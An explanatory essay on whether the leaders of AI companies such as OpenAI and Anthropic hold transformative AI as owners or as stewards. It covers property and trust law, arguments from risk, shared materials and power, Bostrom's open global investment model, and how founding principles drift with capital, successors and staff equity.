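# Stewardship or ownership of transformative AI: can founding principles outlast leaders and technological change?

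## What is the difference between owning a technology and holding it as a steward?

An owner may use a thing, profit from it, sell it and decide what happens to it for their own ends, within the law. A steward also controls a thing, but must use that control to serve other people or a purpose beyond their own interests. Property and trust law has long made this distinction. It now matters in artificial intelligence because the leaders of two of the field's main companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, say they develop AI for the benefit of humanity, while selling it and raising money from investors who want a return. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and seven people who had left it founded Anthropic in 2021. Both companies expect AI to become transformative, meaning able to change economies and societies about as deeply as industrialisation did. If they are right, it matters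 a great deal who may make which decisions about these systems, and for whose benefit.

### Five decisions about one model

Suppose a company has just finished training an AI model. The result is a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights, and everything the model can do depends on them. Whoever controls that file decides whether to release, sell or delay the model, what to do with the profits, and who will control the file next.

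An owner can settle all five by consulting the law and her own wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) gives the example of Jennifer, who owns a steel factory. She may close it in her own interest, however badly this hurts her workers and the town, and she owes nobody an explanation. If the workers occupy the plant, the police will remove them at public expense. The owner of an AI model is in much the same position. She may release it because she needs the revenue, or hold it back to keep prices up, and nobody can demand her reasons as long as she breaks no law or contract.

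A steward has to justify her decisions by the purpose for which she holds the technology. To release a model, she must show that release serves that purpose and does so better than the alternatives, such as selling access through the company's own servers. Publishing the weights is the hardest form of this decision because anyone can copy the file and nobody can recall the copies. While an owner who publishes gives up something of her own, a steward gives up, on other people's behalf, a means of protecting them later.

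Stewardship differs from caution because a steward must justify a delay as seriously as a hasty release. If the purpose is to relieve disease, and the model could shorten the search for a drug, every month of further testing does patients some harm.

An owner selling a technology may look only for the best price. A steward cares about the price only for what the money can do for the purpose. She also has to ask what the buyer intends, because a single unconditional sale to an ordinary owner gives that buyer full title, with the same freedom Jennifer has, and ends the stewardship.

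The law has been strictest about profits. In 1747 Lord Hardwicke, the Lord Chancellor of Great Britain, refused to let a trustee keep trust land he had bought at a public sale, even though nobody had proved fraud. Hardwicke reasoned that a trustee can conceal fraud, so the lack of proof shows little. He would have let the purchase stand only if most of the creditors with a claim on the proceeds had agreed to it. A steward of the model may draw a salary if the terms of her office allow one, but the surplus goes to the purpose for which she holds the model.

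An owner may choose who controls the model next, whether by leaving it to her daughter or selling it to the highest bidder. A steward who chooses her successor must pick someone fit to carry on the purpose for which she holds the model, but often the terms of her stewardship give that choice to someone else.

### Ownership in pieces

The decisions come apart in this way because ownership is itself made of parts. The best-known inventory of them is an essay of 1961, "Ownership", by the Oxford lawyer A. M. Honoré, which Hodgson (2012), in *Editorial introduction to ‘Ownership’ by A. M. Honoré (1961)*, presented to a new readership of economists. Honoré listed eleven "incidents", the standard components of full ownership:

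- the right to possess the thing;
- the right to use it;
- the right to manage it, that is, to decide who uses it and how;
- the right to the income from it;
- the right to the capital, which covers selling the thing, giving it away, consuming it or destroying it;
- the right to security, meaning protection against expropriation;
- transmissibility, so that the interest can pass to heirs and other successors;
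- absence of term, so that the interest does not simply expire on a date;
- a duty not to use the thing harmfully;
- liability to lose it to creditors for unpaid debts;
- residuarity, by which a lesser right such as a lease returns to the owner when it runs out.

Two of the eleven items are burdens, so even a full owner is not completely free. Honoré also thought someone could lack one or another of the items and still be the owner.

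Decisions to release or delay a model fall under the rights to manage and use it. A sale exercises the right to the capital, profits are income, and choosing the next controller depends on transmissibility. Possession needs some adjusting for an AI model because, unlike a car thief, someone who steals the weights can copy them and leave the owner with the original file. Possessing a model therefore means keeping the file secret and controlling the computers that run it.

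Some philosophers think ownership is a single, substantial relation between a person and a thing, as ordinary speech suggests, rather than a bundle of separable rights. The main argument for the bundle view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that entitlements vary widely across laws and kinds of things. Theorists usually treat the right to exclude others as the most important, but the legal theorists Larissa Katz and Hanoch Dagan put more weight on the owner's power to set the agenda for a thing's use. For powerful AI, that power is probably the better test. Someone who decides what a model may do and who may use it holds the part of ownership that most affects everybody else, even if they draw no profit from the model and could never sell it.

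Regulation can also move an owner partway towards stewardship without changing who owns the property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a building in a historic district, which its owner may run as a shop or a hotel but may not demolish. The building is still private property, but if public agencies made enough of the other decisions about it, the "owner" would in effect be carrying out society's choices.

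Companies routinely split ownership. The corporation holds whatever legal rights exist in the weights, shareholders own shares that usually carry a vote and a claim on profits, and directors manage. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, divides the rights that a start-up can hand out into control rights and economic rights. In a typical Silicon Valley company, the founders and investors keep control. OpenAI and Anthropic moved much of it to outsiders with no financial stake, whom Weiss calls "Alignment Stewards". The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board of OpenAI's for-profit company, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) reported. Anthropic divides these rights further. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a guide to the prospectus for the company's planned stock-market listing, members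 of the public who buy shares can gain from a rising price, while the seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters and a separate trust elects most of the board.

Legal rights are only part of control, however. Weiss notes that an AI company depends on people who supply money, computing power and expertise, each of whom can influence its decisions without holding a vote. Even stewards who care only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise fail. A chart of formal rights therefore tends to overstate how freely a steward can act.

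### Fiduciaries and guardians

The law turns control into stewardship mainly through the fiduciary duty, a legal duty to use entrusted power loyally and carefully, for another's benefit or for a set purpose. In a trust, the model case, the trustee holds the legal title and can sign contracts and vote shares as an owner would, but the benefit belongs to the beneficiaries. Loyalty is the rule that Lord Hardwicke enforced. The duty of care can require a trustee to act as well as to refrain from acting. In 1967 an English judge found a breach of duty where trustees held 70 per cent of a company that made shoe accessories and left its manager unsupervised while he took £15,000 from its bank account. The judge reasoned that a trustee with a controlling stake has to keep informed about the business as a prudent owner would.

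A fiduciary is not necessarily a steward for humanity. The directors of an ordinary American business corporation are fiduciaries, but they ultimately serve the shareholders' interests. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those whom the company affects, and a stated public benefit. This duty does not fix how much weight each should get, so two boards could treat the same release decision quite differently and each claim to have complied.

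Some companies go further and appoint guardians, who are directors or trustees charged with protecting a mission and given some power to override investors. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) identify three beliefs behind this choice: that a company should serve society as well as its investors and staff, that directors appointed by investors cannot be relied on to do so, and that guardians can represent society instead. The case for guardians depends mostly on the last belief. Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals" because society never chose them and cannot dismiss them. If guardians sit on a self-perpetuating board, whose members choose their own successors, people outside the board may never have a say.

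A guardian's legal duties do not fill that gap. Fried and Reiter note that a guardian may owe duties to the company, and through it to investors, even though those investors cannot dismiss the guardian for putting the mission above profit. It is also hard to pay guardians for good performance because benefit to society, unlike profit, has no agreed measure. Disinterested directors can still fail through lack of competence, which Weiss distinguishes from conflicts of interest. An outsider with nothing to gain may know less than the company's own engineers about what a model can do.

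### A duty, a promise and a self-description

In arguments about AI companies, "stewardship" can mean a legal duty, a public promise or a self-description. The three differ in what happens when the steward falls short.

If a steward has a legal duty, somebody can go to court, and the court can order her to comply or undo what she did. The duty must come from a binding source, such as a statute, a trust deed or a certificate of incorporation, which is the founding document of a US corporation. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the purpose clause from copies of Anthropic's certificates. In 2021 the company committed itself to developing AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and in later versions the wording is "for the long term benefit of humanity". Both phrases are so broad that the rewording may have changed little in practice, but it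 shows that a company can replace even a binding purpose by following the proper procedure.

A public promise may sound like a legal duty without being enforceable as one. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter, a public statement of principles, that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." The Charter is not OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, and humanity has no standing to sue on it. Employees can resign over a broken promise and critics can publicise it, which sometimes has an effect, but neither group can force the company to keep it.

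*Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a sceptical commentary in the Los Angeles Times, counted 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in Anthropic's 318-page prospectus and set them beside the company's warning that "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". The warning is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks. A company can be obliged to pursue a purpose without being able to guarantee it, just as a doctor must treat a patient with care but cannot guarantee a cure. Companies also write such sentences partly to protect themselves from disappointed investors. Whether Anthropic's directors must pursue the purpose at all depends on its certificate of incorporation and Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations.

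Self-description is the weakest of the three. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic, in the same prospectus, calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This claim about their character and ability may well be true, but it gives nobody a remedy if it stops being true, and it cannot cover a successor the founders have never met.

An owner can turn a promise of stewardship into a legal duty by declaring herself trustee of her own property. Courts then look for a clear intention to create a trust, identifiable property, and either definite beneficiaries or a charitable purpose. A line in a mission statement seldom meets all of these requirements.

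### The succession problem

Suppose the founder of the company with the new model is a steward in the fullest moral sense and has never made a decision for her own gain. If she retires, dies or loses a boardroom vote, her successors can abandon her principles unless something other than her good intentions binds them. This is the succession problem, and it also applies to the founder herself, because she can change her own intentions ten years later, when she is richer and under more pressure.

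In property law, if a landowner lets a neighbour cross her field as a favour, his permission ends when she sells. If she grants him a right of way, later owners must honour it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lawyers say that such rights "run with the land" because they bind successors in title as well as the original parties. A founder's intentions are like the favour. To make them last, she has to turn some of them into obligations attached to the office, the shares or the company, so that they bind the next holder whether or not he shares her views.

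New leaders and new technology can each undermine a founder's principles. A founder might require the company to publish every model so that everyone can benefit. A successor who wants the profits for the shareholders would find this rule in his way. The rule still makes as much sense as it ever did, but he no longer cares about it. Stricter constraints help in that case, such as a rule that he cannot amend alone or a guardian who can refuse him.

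Suppose instead that the founder stays in office but the model changes. The latest version can break into computer networks, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove its safeguards. The founder is as loyal to the purpose as before, but if she follows her own rule to the letter, she will harm the people she wrote it for. Discretion to depart from the rule would help her, but one would want to deny her successor that same discretion.

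Leadership and technology often change at the same time, and outsiders then struggle to tell which change explains a decision. For example, a new chief executive might stop publishing the company's models and say they have become too dangerous. He may be breaking the rule on publishing to serve the purpose behind it, or he may have found a respectable reason to keep a valuable product to himself, and the announcement would read the same either way. To tell the difference, an observer would have to know whether the company gave up any revenue by the decision and whether anyone with the power to refuse had examined the evidence of danger beforehand.

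## Should those who control powerful AI be treated as stewards?

The founders of an AI company can choose to bind themselves as stewards, but whether they ought to is a separate question. Society mostly taxes and regulates the owners of other valuable or dangerous things, such as patents and chemical plants, without calling them trustees for humanity. Anyone who wants to treat AI differently needs a reason, and the usual ones are that AI puts people at risk without their consent, that its makers built it from materials they did not create, and that it gives them power over others.

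### Risk without consent

The argument from risk runs like this:

1. Companies that develop powerful AI expose people outside the company to a risk of grave harm.
2. Most of those people have not agreed to the risk and cannot get out of its way.
3. Anyone who imposes a grave risk on people without their agreement must act with their interests in view, and not only for private ends.
4. Therefore, those who control powerful AI must use it partly on behalf of the people it endangers.

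In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) names two such harms, a catastrophe caused by AI that is misused or pursues the wrong goals, and an extreme concentration of power. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.) People still disagree about how likely either harm is, but the argument requires only that the risk be serious.

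The argument is weakest in its claim about what people owe to those they put at risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, but we don't usually think drivers hold their cars in trust for those pedestrians. Drivers have to drive carefully, carry insurance and pay for the damage they do. Honoré's list of the parts of ownership already includes a duty not to use a thing harmfully, so the argument so far shows only that those who control powerful AI should be careful owners, not that they should be stewards.

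Liability makes an owner count the damage she may do to others, but a court cannot collect more than she has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn $5 billion by releasing a model early, and the release carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion, because bankruptcy caps what it pays. An owner who considers only her own finances will release the model, although the expected damage is twice what she gains. Compulsory insurance would solve this only if an insurer could pay $10 trillion. For harms on this scale, somebody has to weigh the damage to others before the release and for its own sake, as a steward or a competent regulator would.

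The lack of consent is harder to remedy. A steward who weighs everyone's interests and then goes ahead with the release still hasn't asked them. Consent from everyone can't be quite the right requirement, though. It would forbid the release however good the steward, yet delay also affects people who never agreed to it, and governments license power stations without polling every household. The normal substitute is a decision by a body that the affected people can influence, which a private company is not, however conscientious.

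### Materials that belonged to everyone

A different argument looks backwards, to what went into the model:

1. A person may turn part of a common stock into private property only if enough remains for others.
2. AI developers made their models from a common stock of public research and other people's writing.
3. Private control of transformative AI may not leave enough for others.
4. Therefore, those who control it are less than full owners, and owe everyone else a share of the benefits or a say in its use.

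The opening premise comes from John Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1690). Locke held that the earth originally belonged to all mankind in common, and that a man comes to own a piece of it by mixing his labour with it, at least where there is "enough, and as good" left for others. Under this condition, which philosophers call the Lockean proviso, a farmer may fence one field among thousands but not the only spring.

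Language models learn from vast collections of text, mostly written by people who were never asked, and the methods behind them grew partly out of publicly funded university research. But copying a text leaves it available to everyone else, so a company can hardly breach Locke's proviso by using it up. Chips and electricity are limited, however, and rivals may be unable to get what the leader has bought. A translator may also lose her living to a model that does the same work. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick took the proviso to mean that others must not end up worse off than if the thing had stayed in common. On that reading, how a company built its model matters much less than what it does afterwards about prices, access and the people whose work it replaces.

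Locke's premises suggest that AI companies may owe a debt for the work they used, but they do not make the companies stewards. If a builder uses your timber without asking, he owes you the price of the timber, but you do not get to choose his tenants. A writer whose books were used to train a model may deserve payment without gaining a say over its release. A claim based on public research is weaker still, since universities generally publish it for anyone to use, and drug companies have long used it without becoming trustees for patients.

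International lawyers have a slightly stricter version of stewardship. Benvenisti (2015), in *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, recalls an image that the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius took from Cicero, in which the globe is a theatre and each ruler is like a spectator, entitled to his seat for the length of the show. His right to keep the seat does not entitle him to lock others out of the theatre. By the same reasoning, a company could keep its own model to itself, but it would be wrong to use its lead to stop anyone else from building one.

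### Power that property cannot justify

The third argument concerns the relation between people that AI may create:

1. Those who control powerful AI will shape the lives of people who have no part in their decisions.
2. Power over other people needs a justification addressed to those people.
3. Property rights justify control over things, and do not by themselves justify power over people.
4. Therefore, the controllers need some further justification, and the most promising one is that they use their power for those subject to it and answer to them.

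The closest worked-out model of stewardship is about states. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2013) compares the old idea of sovereignty to owning a large estate, cut off from its neighbours by rivers or deserts. He thinks sovereignty today is more like owning a small flat in a crowded tower block of two hundred families, where nobody can move out and what one family does affects all the others.

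Benvenisti (2013, *AJIL Symposium*) gives three reasons to treat states as trustees for foreigners as well as their own citizens. First, people cannot govern themselves through national elections alone if decisions made abroad determine much of their lives. Second, all individuals have equal moral worth, so a government that treats foreigners differently must justify it. Third, the earth belongs to everyone, so a state owes others an explanation for its exclusive use of part of it.

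The duties Benvenisti derives are deliberately modest. A state must consider foreigners' interests, give them a voice in decisions that affect them, and accommodate them when this requires no sacrifice, or even some sacrifice in a catastrophe. It may still put its own citizens first. His trustee is much freer than the one in Lord Hardwicke's case. An AI company that met the same standard would hear outsiders before a major release, publish its reasons, and give way when that required little sacrifice, but could otherwise work for its shareholders.

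The International Court of Justice has since used the phrase "trustees of humanity" when discussing fairness between generations in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. In *Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2026) argues that the opinion supports his theory in several respects. However, the judges were writing about states and greenhouse gases, and the opinion imposes no duty on companies.

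The argument may extend from states to companies. Slawotsky (2013), in *Corporate liability for violating international law under The Alien Tort Statute*, contends that if large global corporations can count as actors similar to sovereigns, they should have similar responsibilities towards the public. The similarity is limited, since no AI company can tax or imprison anyone, and a customer who dislikes its product can usually buy another. But Benvenisti's concern, which covers multinational corporations as well as foreign states, is about people with a "muted voice and no exit options", and both conditions can be tested. An office that buys writing software can switch to another product, while someone whose bank, employer and benefits agency all rely on the same model has almost no exit and no vote in the company that makes it. The argument applies unevenly to most AI products now on sale,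 but it would become very strong if AI proved transformative and only two or three companies controlled the leading models.

In a passage that Benvenisti quotes, Locke calls the legislature "only a fiduciary power to act for certain ends" and says the people may remove or alter it when it betrays that trust. This power to remove is essential to his idea of a trust, even when the legislature behaves well.

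### Answerable to everyone, or to no one?

Even if one of these arguments succeeds, a duty to everyone may be too vague to protect anyone. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) make this case against the idea that company leaders should look after employees, customers, communities and the environment as well as shareholders. They care about these groups but think company law is the wrong tool for protecting them. They say supporters of stakeholder governance seldom settle who counts as a stakeholder or how to weigh one group against another, which leaves both questions to the directors' discretion. The problem is worse when the stakeholder is all of humanity. A new model may help patients, put translators out of work and slightly endanger everyone, so a director can justify nearly any decision by choosing which group to prioritize.

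Their evidence comes mainly from a pledge that the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of big American companies, made in August 2019. Its members promised to run their companies for the benefit of all stakeholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita asked 173 of the companies that signed which person or body had approved the decision. Of the 48 that gave a clear answer, 47 named the chief executive and one named the board. Bebchuk and Tallarita also looked at pay in the 20 companies whose chief executives sat on the Roundtable's own board. On average, 91 per cent of the chief executive's pay depended on performance, mostly financial. Only three of the companies tied the bonus to any measured benefit for stakeholders. At the hotel group Marriott, employee satisfaction determined 1 per cent of total pay and guest satisfaction 2 per cent.

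Most of the companies never answered the survey, and the Roundtable's president explained the missing board votes by saying that most signatories believed they were already running their companies this way. Bebchuk and Tallarita reply that, if so, the pledge changed nothing. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for the figures on pay.

But those companies had let shareholders choose the directors. At OpenAI and Anthropic, outside bodies choose all or most of the board, which relieves directors of some of the pressure that Bebchuk and Tallarita describe. The other half of the critique then applies, however, because leaders who no longer fear shareholders have more room to perform badly or serve their own interests unless somebody else can dismiss them. Fried and Reiter, who complain of "agents without principals," argue that nobody can. Guardians may even damage the mission they were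 supposed to protect.

A better answer is to narrow the duty, because "benefit humanity" gives a court very little to test. The trustees of a hospital fund may serve thousands of patients, but a court can still judge their conduct because the fund's purpose is definite. A court could also judge whether a company had followed a rule against releasing a model until outside experts had checked whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A duty that narrow looks much like regulation, which is what Bebchuk and Tallarita wanted. They also warn that legislators may put off laws to protect the public if people expect companies to do so voluntarily.

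### Who appointed the stewards?

Nobody elected the leaders of OpenAI or Anthropic to act for humanity, and others who claimed such a role have a discouraging record. Colonial powers described themselves as trustees for the peoples they ruled. Benvenisti concedes that governments have often invoked "humanity" to disguise illegitimate intervention. His 2015 essay repeats C. S. Lewis's warning that "a tyranny sincerely exercised for the good of its victims" may be the worst kind.

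His reply is that trusteeship, as he understands it, only limits power. It gives outsiders a voice in the trustee's decisions but gives the trustee no new right to interfere in theirs. Such duties do not require a mandate. In English law, a stranger who takes it upon himself to manage trust property takes on a trustee's duties, even if nobody appointed him. By the same logic, an AI company may owe the public care and candour even if nobody chose it.

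The reply fails when a company uses its stewardship to justify more authority. "We are responsible people, so we should be the ones to build this" is an argument for power, and that power needs a mandate. Some decisions that the company cannot avoid also need one. Once a dangerous and useful model exists, the company is deciding for other people whether it releases the model or holds it back. Consulting others on such decisions helps only if the outcome can go against the company.

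### The case for ordinary ownership

Shareholders know what they want from directors and can vote them out if they don't get it. A company that performs badly for its shareholders also becomes a target for takeover. Bebchuk and Tallarita cite a study by Alex Edmans, Itay Goldstein and Wei Jiang, which found that a fall in valuation from the 75th to the 25th percentile raised the likelihood of an acquisition by about 7 percentage points, when the average likelihood was 6 per cent. Employees, neighbours and people who might die in an accident have no comparable power over a board.

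Ownership also helps companies raise money. Bostrom expects the capital needs of leading AI companies to rise to hundreds of billions of dollars or more, which few private investors can supply. A company that warns investors it may sacrifice their returns for the public good might pay more for capital, or fall behind a rival that gives no such warning.

Both points are sound but limited. Shareholders hold directors to account for returns, so a board could serve them faithfully while doing the world more harm than good, as in the earlier example of the $1 trillion company. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised enormous amounts of capital despite their unusual structures, so investors will evidently accept limited control if they expect enough profit. A stronger case for ownership would combine shareholders with strong outside rules, and Bostrom has worked out a plan of this kind.

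### Bostrom's open global investment

Bostrom's model is a way to develop AGI inside ordinary companies while spreading the shares, and with them the profits and votes, across the world. He describes it most fully for a single American company, which he calls AGI Corp:

1. AGI Corp lists its shares on a stock market. It may be a standard corporation or a public benefit corporation.
2. Private individuals, pension funds and governments around the world buy the shares. Even rival powers may invest, perhaps up to a limit of 20 per cent for any one country.
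3. The company issues several classes of share. In Bostrom's illustration, anyone may buy class A shares, with one vote each, while citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI may also buy class B shares, with ten. Class C shares carry a thousand votes each, and some could go to founders.
4. The company adopts stricter internal oversight than a normal large corporation. Ideally, charities with a mission to benefit humanity own a significant part of it.
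5. The American government helps AGI Corp to a large lead, for example with subsidies, restrictions on competitors' access to chips, and a waiver of antitrust law so that it can buy them up.
6. The same government regulates it. Officials can block an unsafe product, or halt work on more advanced models until the company meets their standards.
7. The government promises never to nationalise the company or tax it punitively. To back up the promise, AGI Corp spreads its data centres over several countries. They might even be built to shut down unless enough foreign governments keep sending a coded signal of approval.

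Another version of the model has several competing companies and omits the special help in the fifth step. Bostrom regards this version as close to present conditions, but he doesn't favor either one. The single-company version is more troubling on Cicero's picture of the theatre, because in it the government helps one spectator lock the doors.

Bostrom has three main reasons for working through share ownership. Courts and investors already understand property rights, whereas a new institution for AGI would be untried. Wide ownership gives powerful people everywhere a stake in keeping the arrangement intact, and a foreign government that shares in the profits has a little less reason to race. Finally, the plan requires fairly small changes, which matters if AGI arrives soon. He proposes the plan tentatively, as an imperfect option that compares well with the realistic alternatives.

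He also claims that it is fairer than nationalisation, and supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If the United States nationalised AGI and every American held an equal stake, about 4.2 per cent of the world's population would own all of it. When one group owns everything in equal shares, the Gini coefficient is one minus that group's share of the population, which here is about 0.96. Bostrom puts the figure for global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, so by this measure even today's very unequal shareholding is more equal than American nationalisation would be.

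The calculation favours Bostrom's model in two ways. It assumes that people would own AGI Corp in the same proportions as they own shares in general, although founders and early backers would start with far larger stakes. It also measures money better than control. If founders held 1 per cent of the shares as class C stock and everyone else held class A, the founders would have 1,000 votes for every 99 held by the rest, or 91 per cent of the total. Bostrom calls his figures illustrative and says that votes should ideally be widely spread. But companies do arrange for founders to keep a majority of shareholder votes, as Anthropic plans to do when it lists its shares.

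Some people think the windfall is unfair. Anyone who believes that the founders of today's AI companies made the world more dangerous will find it hard to accept a plan that makes those founders richer than anyone in history. A defender can answer that the founders invested under the same rules as everybody else, and that it would be wrong to change the rules because they won. Governments could also tax the very largest gains at higher rates, provided the rates stayed well short of confiscation. This is a fair answer about money, but taxing the founders' gains would not reduce their voting power.

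Concentration of power is the more serious problem. If AGI Corp became the most valuable company in the world, it could resist any later attempt to reform it, and an arrangement meant for a transition might become permanent. Bostrom answers that his model requires both the company and the government to approve a dangerous step, whereas a state project needs only the government's approval. This protection works only if the company and the government stay independent of each other. Bostrom observes that defence contractors protect themselves from government by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in important electoral districts, and he expects AGI companies might try similar tactics. If those tactics succeeded, the companies' investors would be safer, but the public could rely less on the government's veto.

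His plan also leaves a need for stewardship. He admits that regulation will be too slow if AI advances very quickly, and that the outcome will then depend more on "the values and competence of the specific individuals" in key positions. Neither shareholders nor legislators can supervise those people hour by hour.

### Public control and its chains of accountability

A national AGI project would answer to a government and, in a democracy, indirectly to voters. Unlike the stock market, this would give people who own no shares a say, but it would exclude people in other countries. By Bostrom's count, an American project would leave 95.8 per cent of humanity without a vote. Secrecy could also prevent Americans from having a say. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President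 Roosevelt had died.

The managers of an international project would answer to member governments, whose influence would depend on the voting rules. Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network, gave its members votes according to their investment and use, and balanced this with a second chamber in which each country had one vote. Such a body could represent more of the people at risk than any national project. But citizens could influence it only indirectly, through their own governments, so someone living under a dictatorship would gain very little. Bostrom, who is arguing for his own model, grants that a collaboration between governments might seem more legitimate than a company in a foreign country.

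### Better controllers or different ones?

The argument from shared materials supports a duty to share the proceeds, but it gives no reason to put anyone else in charge. If the people who now control the leading models paid writers and taxpayers whatever they owed them, they would meet every obligation the argument supports.

Impeccable controllers would address only half of the argument from risk. They would test their models thoroughly and give a stranger's death as much weight as a colleague's, but they would still decide by themselves how much danger strangers should bear. The argument therefore supports imposing a strict duty of care on whoever holds the model and giving an outside body the power to block the most dangerous releases. The company could keep control of everything else.

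Good behaviour answers the argument from power less well than it answers the others. People under a benevolent ruler may live well, but they still cannot remove him. If AI does give a few companies comparable power, the argument supports giving the final say, or at least the right to remove those who have it, to an institution that the affected people can influence. Neither Bostrom's shareholders nor a single nation's voters would fully qualify, and an international body would qualify only to the extent that its member governments represented their people.

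Transferring control would take years, and the duties can apply in the meantime, but they would also need to continue afterwards. If a government nationalised the leading laboratory, its officials would take over the same decisions about its models, and most of the people affected could not vote them out.

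## Why do founding principles weaken when leaders and technology change?

A company can lose its founding purpose even if no successor intends to betray it. People who study charities and social enterprises call this gradual departure mission drift, whether or not the wording of the purpose changes. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for cases where market pressure makes a company drop its social commitments. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies their idea to OpenAI and Anthropic and predicts that both will probably drift towards maximising profit despite their unusual structures. It attributes this mainly to money and to the people paid in shares, but competition, the choice of successors and changes in what words mean can also cause drift.

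### Dependence on new capital

OpenAI initially relied on donations. Its founders came to believe that they could not compete without far more money, so they set up for-profit subsidiaries that could sell investors a share of future profits. Once a company has done this, it has to satisfy its existing investors to attract new ones, and any principle that lowers returns makes the next round harder to raise. The company's purpose can weaken without anyone voting against it, because at each round the directors make a small concession rather than run out of money.

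Founding principles are more likely to weaken when most of an organization's money comes from one source. *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises* identifies heavy dependence on a single provider as a cause of mission drift, although the paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens. OpenAI came close to this kind of dependence. Microsoft was its main investor and also supplied its computing power, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once told an interviewer that the company's work would more or less stop if Microsoft cut off its servers.

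Anthropic has more backers but also needs very large sums. The Los Angeles Times reported that the market expected its share listing to raise about $100 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. Customers or investors will have to supply most of the difference.

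Hart and Zingales describe how a listed company can abandon a principle even if its shareholders would rather keep it. A bidder offers a high price for the shares because he plans to drop a costly principle. Each small shareholder knows her decision won't determine the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible for it, and she sells. The directors anticipate this and drop the principle themselves to raise the share price and keep their jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic have largely prevented this by keeping control of the board away from ordinary shareholders, but they still need to raise money.

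Commercial income can also protect an organisation's purpose. *Nonprofit organizations in between the nonprofit and market spheres*, a review of 49 articles, found that it can make nonprofits more financially stable, although researchers also report many harmful effects. An organisation with steady income can refuse a donor's or an investor's terms. The risk therefore depends more on whether a company could afford to lose its largest backer than on whether it sells things.

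### Successors who agree with their predecessors

A self-perpetuating board will naturally look for new members who share its views, but this can weaken its founding purpose because the directors compare candidates with themselves rather than with the founders. If they have already accepted a few compromises, a candidate who objects to those compromises looks extreme and one who accepts them looks sensible, so the next board starts with the compromises in place. If each generation of directors kept 90 per cent of its predecessors' commitments, only 59 per cent would remain after five changes of generation, although nobody would have seen a large change. Resignations speed this up, because the people who mind most about a compromise are the most likely to leave, and those who minded less then choose their replacements.

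OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him a few days later. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the company replaced directors focused on safety mostly with senior people from government and the technology industry. This fits the pattern of founding principles weakening when leaders change, but the new directors may also have been better qualified to oversee such a large company.

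Haveman and Khaire (2004), in *Survival beyond succession*, tracked 2,593 American magazines founded between 1741 and 1860. Their estimates imply that the rate of closure rose by roughly three-quarters when a founding editor left. The departure of a founding publisher, who looked after finances and printing, had no statistically clear effect. This suggests that an organisation suffers most from losing the person who controls the substance of its work.

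Haveman and Khaire also report that losing the editor did more harm at religious and reforming magazines than at general or scientific ones, and they reason that a zealous founder is hard to replace with someone equally zealous. This result is less secure because their results table labels the ideology scale in the opposite direction from the one their text requires. They found weak evidence that ties to a church, college or similar body reduced the harm at ideological magazines, perhaps because such a body could help find a successor who shared the creed. The study measures whether magazines closed, not whether they kept their principles, so an anti-slavery magazine that abandoned the cause but kept publishing would count as a survivor.

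Losing a founder can also make an organisation more rigid. Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded* summarises research by Minjae Kim and J. Daniel Kim, who found that start-ups that lose a founder are much less likely to relocate or move into a new industry. A founder's successors might therefore keep the founder's rules for longer, including a rule to publish every model after publication had become dangerous. They may also face more outside pressure. Nonprofit Quarterly warns that funders with their own agendas are more likely to reveal them once a nonprofit's founder has gone.

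### Staff whose wealth depends on the share price

Start-ups rarely have enough cash to pay scarce engineers what they could earn elsewhere, so they pay partly in shares. Engineers on a salary alone prefer a stable employer, but shares give them a reason to favor risk, because they gain a great deal if a risky strategy succeeds and lose much less if it fails. Delaying a model then costs them money. If enough of them oppose a delay, they can threaten to leave, and the board has to listen because the company cannot run without them.

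*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees or suppliers who have a large stake in a company's future profits and can also cripple it by leaving. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, outside investors began to withdraw from deals that would have let staff sell their shares, and considered valuing the shares at nothing. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. A share sale the following February valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The chapter describes its account of people's motives as speculative, and staff who trusted Altman or thought the board had behaved badly would have made the same threat.

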